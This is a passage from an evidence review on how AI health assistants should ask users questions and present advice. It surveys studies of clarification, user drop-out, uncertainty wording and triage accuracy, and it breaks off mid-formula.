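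In these conversations the patient revealed the decisive facts on schedule, whatever the model asked. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated the vomiting and leg cases with a language model playing the patient and answering only what it was asked. The long ride came up in all six conversations about the leg. Before the script required the simulated patient to mention the skipped insulin, diabetes came up in one of the three vomiting conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Once the patient mentioned the insulin, all the models recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care.

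The wording of the instruction may explain part of this failure. It tells the model to ask what would most change the urgency, then lists age, the location, severity and timing of the symptom, and the danger signs for that kind of symptom. It doesn't list existing illnesses or medicines, so a model that worked through the list could follow the instruction well and never ask about insulin. Adding one item might fix this case, but the fact that matters most for the next patient could be a recent operation or a pregnancy.

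The experiment is too small to show how often models make these mistakes. It has four cases, and the 12 results in each column are repeated tests of those four, with one run each. Hua and colleagues also judged the transcripts themselves, without hiding which ones came from the instructed models, and had no doctors answer the same messages for comparison. The experiment included no harmless cases, so it can't show whether the instruction would make models question people needlessly about an ordinary stomach bug. The final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction.

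### What missing facts cost a model

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, removed one kind of information at a time from medical exam questions to find out which kinds matter most. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on questions from MedQA, a collection based on the American licensing exam, and on harder questions from the study site Medbullets.

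On MedQA, the models lost the most accuracy without physical examination findings or test results. The history of the current illness and the patient's past history mattered next most, and details such as age and sex mattered least. On the harder questions, the history of the current illness mattered most. An assistant usually can't get findings or results from a user at home, but it can ask for the history.

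These rankings are averages over many questions, so an assistant can't use them to decide what to ask a particular user. The vomiting patient's diabetes, for example, falls under past history, which was never among the two most important categories overall. Collecting everything isn't a safe alternative either, because some models did slightly better on certain questions without the patient's age and sex or without miscellaneous details. The models also had answer options, which may have helped them guess what was missing.

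Lim and colleagues found another reason to ask about a user's own explanation before relying on it. When the prompt stated that other physicians had ruled out the correct answer, models made more mistakes, especially if the wording was confident. Patients don't have a physician's authority, but they can be just as confident in their own explanation, such as that the chicken they ate made them ill.

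### Tests in which the model has to ask

Researchers began building tests of question-asking well before these models came out. MediQ, from 2024, gave a model part of a case and let it question a simulated patient before answering. Simply telling models to ask questions made their answers worse. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, take this as a sign that good questioning is hard to build. CRAFT-MD, published in 2025, turned written cases into conversations, and models diagnosed them less accurately in that form. Both tests used models that are now old.

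Newer models still have trouble in at least one specialty, psychiatry. In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records into simulated patients. The model has to interview each patient, request examinations, make a diagnosis and plan treatment. The researchers compared its work at each stage with the original record.

| | Interview | Examinations requested | Diagnostic category |
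|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.1% | 23.0% | 70.2% |
| Baichuan-M2, a medical model | 51.3% | 24.8% | 80.6% |
| Medical trainees | 78.2% | 71.1% | 81.4% |
| Human experts | 82.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

GPT-5.5 conducted the best interviews of the models in the published comparison but scored about nine points below the trainees. It did far worse at requesting the examinations in the record. Part of that gap may reflect hospital routine, which the clinicians would know but a model might not. Baichuan-M2 recovered much less information in its interviews than GPT-5.5 but chose the right diagnostic category more often, so a better interview does not guarantee a better conclusion. A psychiatric interview also covers far more than an assistant would need to decide whether someone should see a doctor today.

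### How developers train models to ask

The easiest way to make a model ask more questions is to instruct it to, but it will still choose those questions based on its earlier training. Further training can change how it chooses.

One method trains an assistant to ask questions that lead to better final answers. The developer removes some facts from a complete request and shows the assistant only the shortened version. A simulated user has the missing facts and reveals them if asked. A program then scores the result, and training makes the questions that led to high scores more common. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses removed facts in this way and tries to train assistants to work within the effort a user is willing to make.

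The difficult step is the scoring. According to the same paper, some earlier researchers used an oracle, here a source that supplies a reference response, and selected the conversations that made this response most likely. In a simple version, the credit for a question would be

log P(oracle's response | conversation with the answer) − log P(oracle's response | conversation without it).

Suppose the oracle advises an urgent visit. A question about the insulin scores highly if the answer raises the probability of that response from 5% to 60%, while a question about diarrhoea scores zero if the answer leaves it at 5%. This score resembles the value of information but has no term for harm, so a question that helps the model predict nine sentences about fluids could score higher than one that changes the single sentence about going to hospital. A developer could correct for this by scoring the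 recommended action with losses like those in the ketoacidosis example.

Another method trains the model to imitate conversations in which someone asks good questions. Imitation needs no score, but the model may learn what a good question sounds like without learning when the answer matters. With either method, training on simulated users also adapts the model to people who answer everything clearly.

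A third approach takes the choice of questions away from the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a system around 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide. Each chart consists of yes-or-no questions that lead to a recommendation, such as self-care or an emergency visit. The system works in three steps, using instructions and no additional training:

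1. A search compares the user's age, sex and first sentence with descriptions of the charts and finds the ten closest. A language model then picks one.
2. After each reply, a second model call decides whether the user has answered the question, and whether the answer is a clear yes or no. If it is unclear, the system asks again.
3. A third call puts the next question or the recommendation into friendly language.

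Clinicians can inspect every question in advance. Each answer in a chart leads to a different next step, so most of the questions should be able to change the advice. In tests with simulated users, the system handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably. It picked the right chart 84.7% of the time, and the right chart was among the search's top three results in 95.3% of cases, which is the figure in the paper's abstract.

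If errors were independent, the system would read the answers to five questions without a mistake about 96% of the time. Since it chooses the right chart 84.7% of the time, it would get both the chart and all five answers right in about 81% of conversations. Choosing the chart is the weaker step, and it depends on the user's first sentence, the part most likely to mislead. Someone with a clot who complains of a pulled muscle could be given the wrong chart and still answer every question on it correctly.

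### What happened when real people used them

Google ran the three main studies of question-asking assistants with real users, and all three used versions of its own Gemini models.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. From June 2025 to April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant, assigned at random. The basic version let the user lead. Two versions asked the standard questions of a medical history; one followed a fixed list and the other could skip irrelevant questions. The last two chose their own questions, and one also showed its list of possible diagnoses after every message. Some participants later reported what a healthcare provider had diagnosed, and clinicians checked whether the assistant's top five diagnoses included it in 517 of these cases.

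Each of the four versions that asked questions was significantly more accurate than the basic one, and the paper reports an average advantage of 27.57%. The versions that asked standard questions included the diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions did so 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good reason to ask questions, but no evidence that questions chosen by the model work better than a standard list.

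The advantage over the basic version may be inflated. One passage says that the researchers told the basic version to list possible diagnoses, but a footnote says that it had no special instruction to produce such a list at the end. Some of its failures may therefore have occurred because the conversation ended without a list, rather than because important facts were missing. The study also scored the assistant's list, not what users concluded or did, so it provides evidence about input loss but not output loss.

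Breda and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to newer Gemini models, which did only slightly better than the original at finding the diagnosis. A stronger model can reason better about what a user has said, but it can't ask for information missing from a finished conversation. The comparison doesn't show how well the newer models would have conducted the interviews.

An assistant can ask many questions and still learn little, as happened in one poor conversation. The user typed only "Fatigue". The assistant asked how long it had lasted, whether it came and went, how severe it was and what other symptoms the user had. The user replied "Headache", and the assistant then asked a batch of questions about that. The user had reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, which affects the thyroid, but the clinicians judged that the conversation didn't contain enough to support it.

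*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) describes a smaller study of an agent that interviews people about memory problems. Users rated the experience well but made similar complaints. One wanted the agent to split up messages that contained two or three questions, and another found some questions repetitive. Only 19 of the 30 participants filled in the questionnaire, and seven interviews ended early because the agent mistook something for a request to stop.

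### Whether users accept the questions

A user who came for an answer may find questions tiresome and leave. Evidence on whether this happens comes from which assistants people prefer and how many people abandon the conversation.

Sayres and colleagues studied preferences in three rounds of interviews and one larger experiment, with 163 people who asked about their own health. In the first round, 8 of 10 participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before answering to one that answered immediately. Some said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

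The second round shows how easily this benefit can disappear. The assistant gave long answers with its questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Others skimmed past the questions or didn't realise the assistant needed a reply. One took them for rhetorical questions to think about. In July 2026, ChatGPT used the same layout when it replied to the food poisoning message from Hua and colleagues' paper, asking about major medical conditions only after a long passage on fluids, bland food and warning signs.

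Google's researchers then moved the answer into a separate column so that the questions stood alone in the conversation. In the final experiment, 130 people tried both this assistant and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The new assistant asked specific questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. People who wanted to know the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with the new assistant (5.0 turns, compared with 3.3).

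Participants found the new assistant more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But they had no clear preference for which assistant to use for a future topic, and were neutral about which was more efficient. The assistants differed in both layout and questions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also can't show whether questions make people leave, because participants had to spend at least three minutes with each assistant.

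*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured how many people left. The study randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to either an assistant that prepared them for a doctor's appointment or a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both used the same model. The assistant asked about the user's symptoms and history, explained what to expect and helped them plan what to ask the doctor.

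| | Minimal chatbot | Structured assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Left before completing the preparation | 41.1% | 42.5% |
| Felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Wanted to use it again | 65.8% | 76.6% |

This is the best available evidence against the worry that questions make people leave, but it is not strong. Only 141 conversations were with the minimal chatbot, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in drop-out is from 7 percentage points lower with the structured assistant to 10 points higher. The assistants also differed in much more than their questions. The ratings come from about half of the conversations, and people who left in annoyance were probably less likely to fill in a survey. More than four in ten users left early in both groups, which is a lot for people who had volunteered to prepare for an appointment.

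Clinicians rated the structured assistant's collection of background information as comprehensive in 74.6% of the completed conversations they reviewed, compared with 63.9% for the minimal chatbot. But Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' and users' ratings of the same conversation. A developer who keeps only the questions that users like could therefore remove important ones.

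Some people may be put off by chatting with a chatbot, whatever it asks. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) describes a trial with parents about vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The odds that a parent completed the main survey were about half as high in the two chatbot groups as in a group that received no message. The two chatbots had different conversational styles but lost nearly the same share of parents. The trial didn't test whether asking more questions made a difference. In the SymptomAI study, about 40,000 people enrolled and 13,917 completed a conversation, but the paper doesn't break these figures down by version, so it's unclear whether the questions put people off.

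The harm done when a user leaves depends on what the assistant already knows. Suppose anyone who leaves stays at home. The assistant would have recommended home care to the vomiting user anyway, so a user who leaves when asked about insulin is hardly worse off than if the assistant hadn't asked. Even if 40% left at that point, the question would still save 0.6 × 1.55 = 0.93 units per user.

Once a user has answered yes to the insulin question, leaving the conversation becomes far more dangerous. Staying at home now has an expected loss of about 138, compared with 4.3 for an urgent visit. If one more question made just 1% of these users leave before they heard the advice, it would add 1.3 units of expected loss per user, nearly as much as the expected benefit of asking about insulin. The assistant should therefore recommend the urgent visit in its next message and ask any other questions after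 that.

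## How an assistant should state its conclusion so that the user can act on it

In the Oxford trial, users typically got several possible conditions in fluent prose and seemed not to know which to keep. Better wording can make the main recommendation easier to find, remember and follow, but it can't give users the medical knowledge to tell whether that recommendation is right.

### How well users can judge an answer

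In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models each answer the same 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it.

| Average rating | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
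| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople trusted all three about equally. The laypeople did notice which models gave clearer steps, and their ranking on clarity matched the physicians' ranking on accuracy. Within each model's 30 answers, however, the two ratings had no correlation distinguishable from chance, so clear steps aren't a good sign that an answer is correct. The study was small, with only ten lay raters, most of them young women in Europe.

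*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports a similar result with answers chosen for their quality. Participants could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

A model may have information about its own reliability that its prose doesn't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right, judging only from its explanation. When a right answer and a wrong one were paired at random, the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, was higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.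 People also generally overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

### The action first, then a short reason

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reports a May 2026 test in which the researchers told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. It first advised sitting down and sipping water, and then said to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe or came with any of about a dozen other signs. Next it listed common causes, and it ended with the questions it needed answered. Each part was reasonable, but a dizzy person would have had to work out which one to act on.

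For the student with the sudden headache, a clearer reply would be "Go to an emergency department now. A sudden, severe headache with a stiff neck can mean bleeding around the brain." Memory research gives some support for putting the advice first. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Philip Ley found that people best remembered the medical statements they heard first and those they thought most important.

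There is also evidence against long explanations. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of a model's explanations from about nine words, with no reasons, to around a hundred. As the explanations got longer, people grew more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Giving no reason at all, though, can make users less likely to accept a correct answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. When the AI was right and gave no links, 67.2% of participants agreed with an unexplained answer and 78.2% with an explained one. Some said that one-sentence answers felt incomplete. But explanations also increased agreement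 with wrong answers, from 78.2% to 82.8%, and cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer from 71.4% to 28.2%. Fewer follow-up questions could do harm in an advice task, because such a question may bring out a fact the user had omitted.

Another objection to leading with an action is that the assistant may not know enough to choose one. CARE-Bench tests this on 269 stages of reconstructed patient conversations, where the right response is to ask for information or to recommend self-care, a routine appointment or urgent care. Hua and colleagues tried 11 models with and without an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The average F1 over the four responses ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 without the instruction and from 46.9 to 63.4 with it, and ten of the 11 models improved. But when the right response was to ask for information, the instructed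 models did so only 33.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and classified the replies, so the exact scores deserve some caution. If the assistant needs an answer before it can advise, it should put the question first, along with any immediate precaution.

### One recommendation or a ranked list

An assistant can recommend one level of care and mention two or three possible causes as the reason for it. The user needs one recommendation because they can't both stay at home and go to hospital. Several causes may be plausible, though, and some may call for the same action. For example, the user doesn't have to choose between a haemorrhage and meningitis if both mean going to hospital now.

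When the causes call for different actions, whether the assistant should give one answer or a list depends on how well the user can pick from the list. Suppose the model's first suggestion is right 60% of the time, and the right answer is among its first three 85% of the time. A user who picks at random from the three is right only about 28% of the time. The list gives better results than the first suggestion alone only if the user picks the right entry in more than about 71% of the cases where it is listed (60 divided by 85). A specialist might manage that, but the Oxford participants fell far short.

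If an assistant gives only one recommendation and it is wrong, the user has nothing to compare it with. With a list, a patient may be able to rule out a suggestion, perhaps because a surgeon has already removed the organ involved. Ranking the list also shows the user which entry the model rates highest. But if the list runs from most dangerous to least, readers may take it as an order of likelihood, and one participant in Kopka and colleagues' interviews became alarmed by a list that began with the most dangerous possibility.

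### How to state likelihood

Words such as "common" and "rare" mean very different things to different people. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) tested them on 120 patients at a heart clinic in Leeds who were taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Some patients read the risk of a side effect in words and others in numbers, and then they estimated their own chance of getting it.

| Side effect | What patients read | Average estimate |
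|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "Common" | 34.2% |
| Constipation | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | "Rare" | 18% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 2.1% |

Patients overestimated the risk in both formats, but much more when they read it in words. If a writer wants to keep the words, a numerical range beside them helps. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested phrases from the United Nations' climate reports in 24 countries and found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared next to the phrase.

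Psychologists often recommend natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single group. In percentages, the earlier insulin example is that 0.2% of users have ketoacidosis, and that 80% of those users and 1% of the rest take insulin. In natural frequencies, 116 of 10,000 users take insulin, and 16 of those have ketoacidosis. The second version makes the answer much easier to see. The 48 physicians in Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) solved 10% of such problems when they were stated in percentages and 46% when they were stated in natural frequencies. In McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis, the shares were about 4% and 24%.

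These experiments test whether people can do a calculation, which the assistant could do for them. When people only have to read the finished figures, natural frequencies lose their advantage. Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) randomly assigned 2,944 American adults to different formats for a drug's benefits and harms, and people understood percentages slightly better than natural frequencies. So an assistant could write either "14%" or "14 in 100".

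A number without a recommendation can still mislead. A user who reads that ketoacidosis has a 14% chance may decide to stay home, although in that example anything above 0.5% justified an urgent visit. The assistant should recommend the visit first, then explain that most people with these answers don't have ketoacidosis but that missing it is dangerous. The strongest reason to leave numbers out is that the model may not have a sound basis for them, in which case it should just say that the condition is unlikely but serious.

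### What would change the advice, and when to get help

An assistant can state the facts its advice depends on: "This advice assumes that you don't have diabetes and don't take insulin." Users who can't evaluate the medical reasoning can usually tell whether that sentence is true of them, and someone who left out that they take insulin gets another chance to mention it.

The evidence for this is indirect. Some of the wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* came with explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. They could catch some mistakes when checking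 took no special knowledge, but they still missed most of them. Only three questions had such contradictions, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

Doctors who send a patient home usually say which symptoms should prompt a return, a practice called safety-netting. It works best when they also say how long the illness is likely to last, because people are poor at judging this. Ebell, Lundgren and Youngpairoj (2013) found that adults in Georgia expected a cough to last about 7 to 9 days, while the average in published studies was nearly 18. A user who isn't given a realistic duration may mistake an ordinary cough for one that is getting worse.

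Francis and colleagues (2009) found no sign that telling parents when to seek further help frightens many of them into unnecessary visits. They tested a booklet for parents of children with coughs and similar infections, which explained how long the illness should last and when to come back. They randomly assigned 61 British practices, with 558 children, to use the booklet or not. Within two weeks, 12.9% of children in the booklet group returned, compared with 16.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was far too small to show whether the booklet helped parents spot rare, serious illness. Clinicians also went through the booklet with parents, which a chatbot's list doesn't reproduce. A dozen signs in one sentence, as in the dizziness reply, may be too many for anyone to use.

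### What the user remembers and passes on

Patients forget or misremember much of what doctors tell them. Laws and colleagues (2018) recorded visits to specialists and interviewed the patients about a week later. The patients recalled 49% of the decisions and recommendations unaided and another 36% with a prompt. They misremembered or forgot the remaining 15%. A chat stays on the screen, so forgetting matters less, but a user can still misread it or fail to find the important sentence again.

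Clinicians can check understanding with teach-back, in which the patient repeats the advice in their own words and the clinician corrects any mistakes. Griffey and colleagues (2015) tested it in a randomized trial with 254 emergency patients who had limited health literacy. Patients who did teach-back understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up better than those who got ordinary discharge instructions. They did not feel that they understood more, which suggests that asking "Is that clear?" is a poor substitute for teach-back.

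Evidence that teach-back improves health is weaker. Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded 74 patients with diabetes and their physicians. The physicians checked patients' understanding of only 12% of new concepts. Patients whose physicians checked were more likely to have good blood sugar control (odds ratio 9), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 75, and the physicians chose whom to check.

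A chatbot could use teach-back, which means checking that the user understood the advice by having them restate it. It could ask, "What will you do tonight, and what would make you go to hospital?" The answer might reveal that the user has confused "go today" with "go if it gets worse". But teach-back would reinforce a wrong recommendation as much as a right one. It also takes another message, and that delay isn't worth it for someone who needs to leave for hospital at once.

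If the advice is to see a clinician, the assistant can write a short summary for the user to take along. The models in the earlier four-case test usually did this when instructed to. The best evidence that structured summaries help comes from handovers between hospital doctors. Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied a programme called I-PASS at nine hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions before and after it began. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The study had no control group, and the programme also included training and required the doctor receiving the patient to repeat the main points, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the written summary.

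If a chatbot's summary opens with "probable migraine" and that is wrong, the clinician may start from the model's mistake. It would be safer to begin with the symptoms, their timing, existing illnesses and medicines, in words the user has checked, and to put the model's suspected diagnosis last.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

To find out whether any of these choices improves reliance, researchers have to measure how far people follow advice. For numerical estimates, they often use the weight of advice:

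weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 300 chickpeas, a model advises 500, and the person changes the guess to 450. The person moved three quarters of the way to the model's figure, so the weight given to the advice is 150/200 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

You can't tell from the weight whether the person should have moved. Someone who guesses 300, is advised 500 and settles on 450 has the same weight whether the jar holds 450 or 300, though the advice helped in the first case and hurt in the second. Averages can also hide what individuals do. In an experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), many people either kept their first estimate or adopted the model's outright. An average weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which half did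 each.

For questions with fixed options, Bo and colleagues counted how often people who first gave a different answer switched to the model's, separately for right and wrong advice. Good reliance means switching often when the advice is right and rarely when it is wrong.

### Tests of disclaimers and uncertainty marks

Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 participants to one of four versions of GPT-4o's advice. The first was ordinary advice. The second added a reminder to verify the information. The third highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and the fourth gave the reasoning but left the reader to work out the answer. Everyone answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars, both before and after seeing the advice. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

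| Logic questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that participants followed. Highlighting and implied answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice. They also seem to have made people less likely to follow right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. None of the three aids significantly changed participants' final scores.

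The disclaimer worked on the logic questions, but no version clearly improved that ratio for the jars. Leaving out the final figure made people less likely to move towards the advice at all, whether it was helpful (67% did, down from 91%) or unhelpful (57%, down from 85%). Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day. The logic result could also depend on the particular questions, since there were only two of each kind.

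Highlighting the words a model is uncertain about can make people trust its wrong answers more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Participants who saw uncertain words highlighted agreed with 88.6% of the right answers and 57.3% of the wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% in a group without any marks. Highlighting evidently made the answers more convincing without helping people tell right ones from wrong ones. Two other groups saw either a single uncertainty score or a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. Neither aid increased agreement, but people with the diagram opened fewer links and ran fewer searches. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

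Plain words of doubt have helped users, at least with an unreliable model. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes a test in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and the AI was right half the time. When half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", people got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the same answers without the phrase. With impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but", people got 67.9% right, and the gain over 63.9% could be chance. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, mostly by searching the web. The AI expressed doubt regardless of whether its answer was right, so the doubt helped by making people more careful in general.

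General warnings about AI can lower people's trust in it without making them more confident about when to rely on it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health reduced it more than general ones. Confidence about when to rely on a model did not rise overall, though it rose among participants who knew more about AI and fell among those who liked analytical thinking less. The researchers measured attitudes, not decisions, so we don't know how the cards affect whether people follow good advice.

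### Why clearer advice also makes mistakes more persuasive

Wording that makes right advice easier to follow usually does the same for wrong advice, since the user often can't tell them apart. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that firmer wording increases the share of users who follow advice by 20 percentage points, whether the advice is right or wrong. Suppose also that half the users who reject wrong advice would find the right answer themselves. Among 100 users, firmer wording has these effects:

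| Model is right for | Right decisions gained | Right decisions lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 users | 18 | 1 | +17 |
| 60 users | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| 30 users | 6 | 7 | −1 |

In the first row, firmer wording persuades 18 more of the 90 users with right advice (20% of them) and 2 more of the 10 with wrong advice, one of whom would otherwise have been right. In general, if *a* is the model's accuracy, *r* and *w* are the increases in following right and wrong advice, and *s* is the share of people rejecting wrong advice who get the answer right themselves, then

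net gain = a × r − (1 − a) × w × s.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding an explanation to an answer with links increased agreement by 6.5 points when the answer was right and by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The questions had only two options, so everyone who rejected a wrong answer was right and *s* is 1. By a rough calculation, the explanation then helps if the model is right more than 57% of the time. The impersonal words of doubt in *I’m Not Sure, But…* help only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. They reduced accuracy by 11.7 points when the answer was right and raised it by 15.2 when it was wrong, so adding them at random to the answers of a model that is right 90% of the time would lower users' accuracy by about 9 points. Most of these experiments used an AI that was right half the time, which makes caution look better than it would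 with a good model. People would probably also treat a reliable model differently after using it for a while.

Counting right decisions leaves out how bad each mistake is. In the first row of the table, firmer wording gains 18 right decisions and loses one. If the lost decision is a missed emergency that does 20 times as much harm as each gained decision does good, users are worse off. An assistant can therefore be firmer when it sends someone to hospital than when it tells them to stay at home, because mistaken reassurance usually does more harm than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

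Links to sources seem to partly avoid the trade-off. When answers came without explanations, adding links increased agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and reduced agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The researchers had chosen links that were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim poorly.

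An assistant can also reduce the trade-off by being firm only when it is probably right. Steyvers and colleagues used versions of each explanation that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". When they kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely. People's own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer when the model was unsure. Someone with a medical problem can call a doctor, so honest doubt could be more useful to them than it was in the experiment.

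A model's internal confidence is also limited because it reflects only the facts the model was given. Wording that matches this confidence can't alert the user to a missing fact, such as that a headache began suddenly, so the assistant should also state what its advice assumes.

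## Why exam scores and simulated users do not predict results with people

Collecting responses for the Oxford trial took nearly eight weeks. Developers can get faster results by giving a model exam questions or vignettes, or by having it talk to a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play the person seeking advice. These tests need no participants, but each replaces part of what a person does in an advice task.

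| Test | Who chooses the facts the model receives | Who gives the answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | The exam's author | The model, from a list of options |
| Vignette | The author of the case | The model |
| Simulated user | A second model that has the whole case | Either model, depending on the test |
| Human trial | A person | A person |

Exam questions and vignettes can't reveal input loss or output loss, because nobody has to describe the case or act on the advice. A simulated conversation can reveal both, but only if the model playing the user leaves out facts and overlooks advice about as often as people do.

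### Exam questions about the same illnesses

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores would have predicted their trial's results. They took the 236 exam questions from MedQA that mentioned a condition from one of their ten answer keys. Pneumonia and anaemia had 40 questions each, but tinnitus had only six. They then compared each model's exam score for an illness with its users' score on the matching vignette, which gave 30 pairs of scores for naming conditions and 30 for dispositions.

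The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in all 30 pairs for conditions and in 26 of 30 for dispositions. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' scores, so the exam did not show which illnesses users would get right. The size of the gap between the two sets of scores proves little, because choosing from listed options is a different task from naming a condition unprompted. An exam that always scored 40 points too high would still be useful if users did better on the illnesses with higher exam scores.

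Noise may explain some of the missing correlation. There were only six questions on tinnitus, so one more right answer raises the score by 17 points. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether a model with much better exam results overall would help its users more.

### Testing a model's judgment of urgency with vignettes

A vignette test can cover a decision a user has to make, such as whether to go to hospital. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well symptom checkers, language models and laypeople choose a level of care.

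| | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of overall accuracy | 11.5–90.0% | 57.8–76.0% | 47.3–62.4% |
| Average, emergencies | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Average, non-urgent cases that need a doctor | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Average, self-care cases | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models, all now old, did better overall than laypeople but rarely recognised when someone could stay at home. No study in the review let patients describe their own symptoms to a language model. Most studies used invented, clear-cut cases, and 17 of the 19 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect.

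Overall accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of cases. A language model with the averages in the table would score 83% on a test with 10% emergencies, 80% non-urgent cases and 10% self-care cases. The same model would score 41% if 30% of the cases were non-urgent and 60% were self-care. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models, but half of its 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that always answered "emergency department" would have scored 50%.

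Newer models still tend to be too cautious. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study at the Technical University of Berlin in which researchers gave 45 real patients' cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each. The best version was right 74% of the time, and accuracy had improved little since GPT-4. Cases where self-care would have been enough accounted for 70% of the errors. On 42% of the cases, GPT-5 was right on some attempts and wrong on others, though the text was identical each time. The set included few emergencies, so the study is weak evidence of how well the models recognise them.

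Such results do limit what users can achieve. If *a* is the share of cases the model gets right, then

user's accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r,

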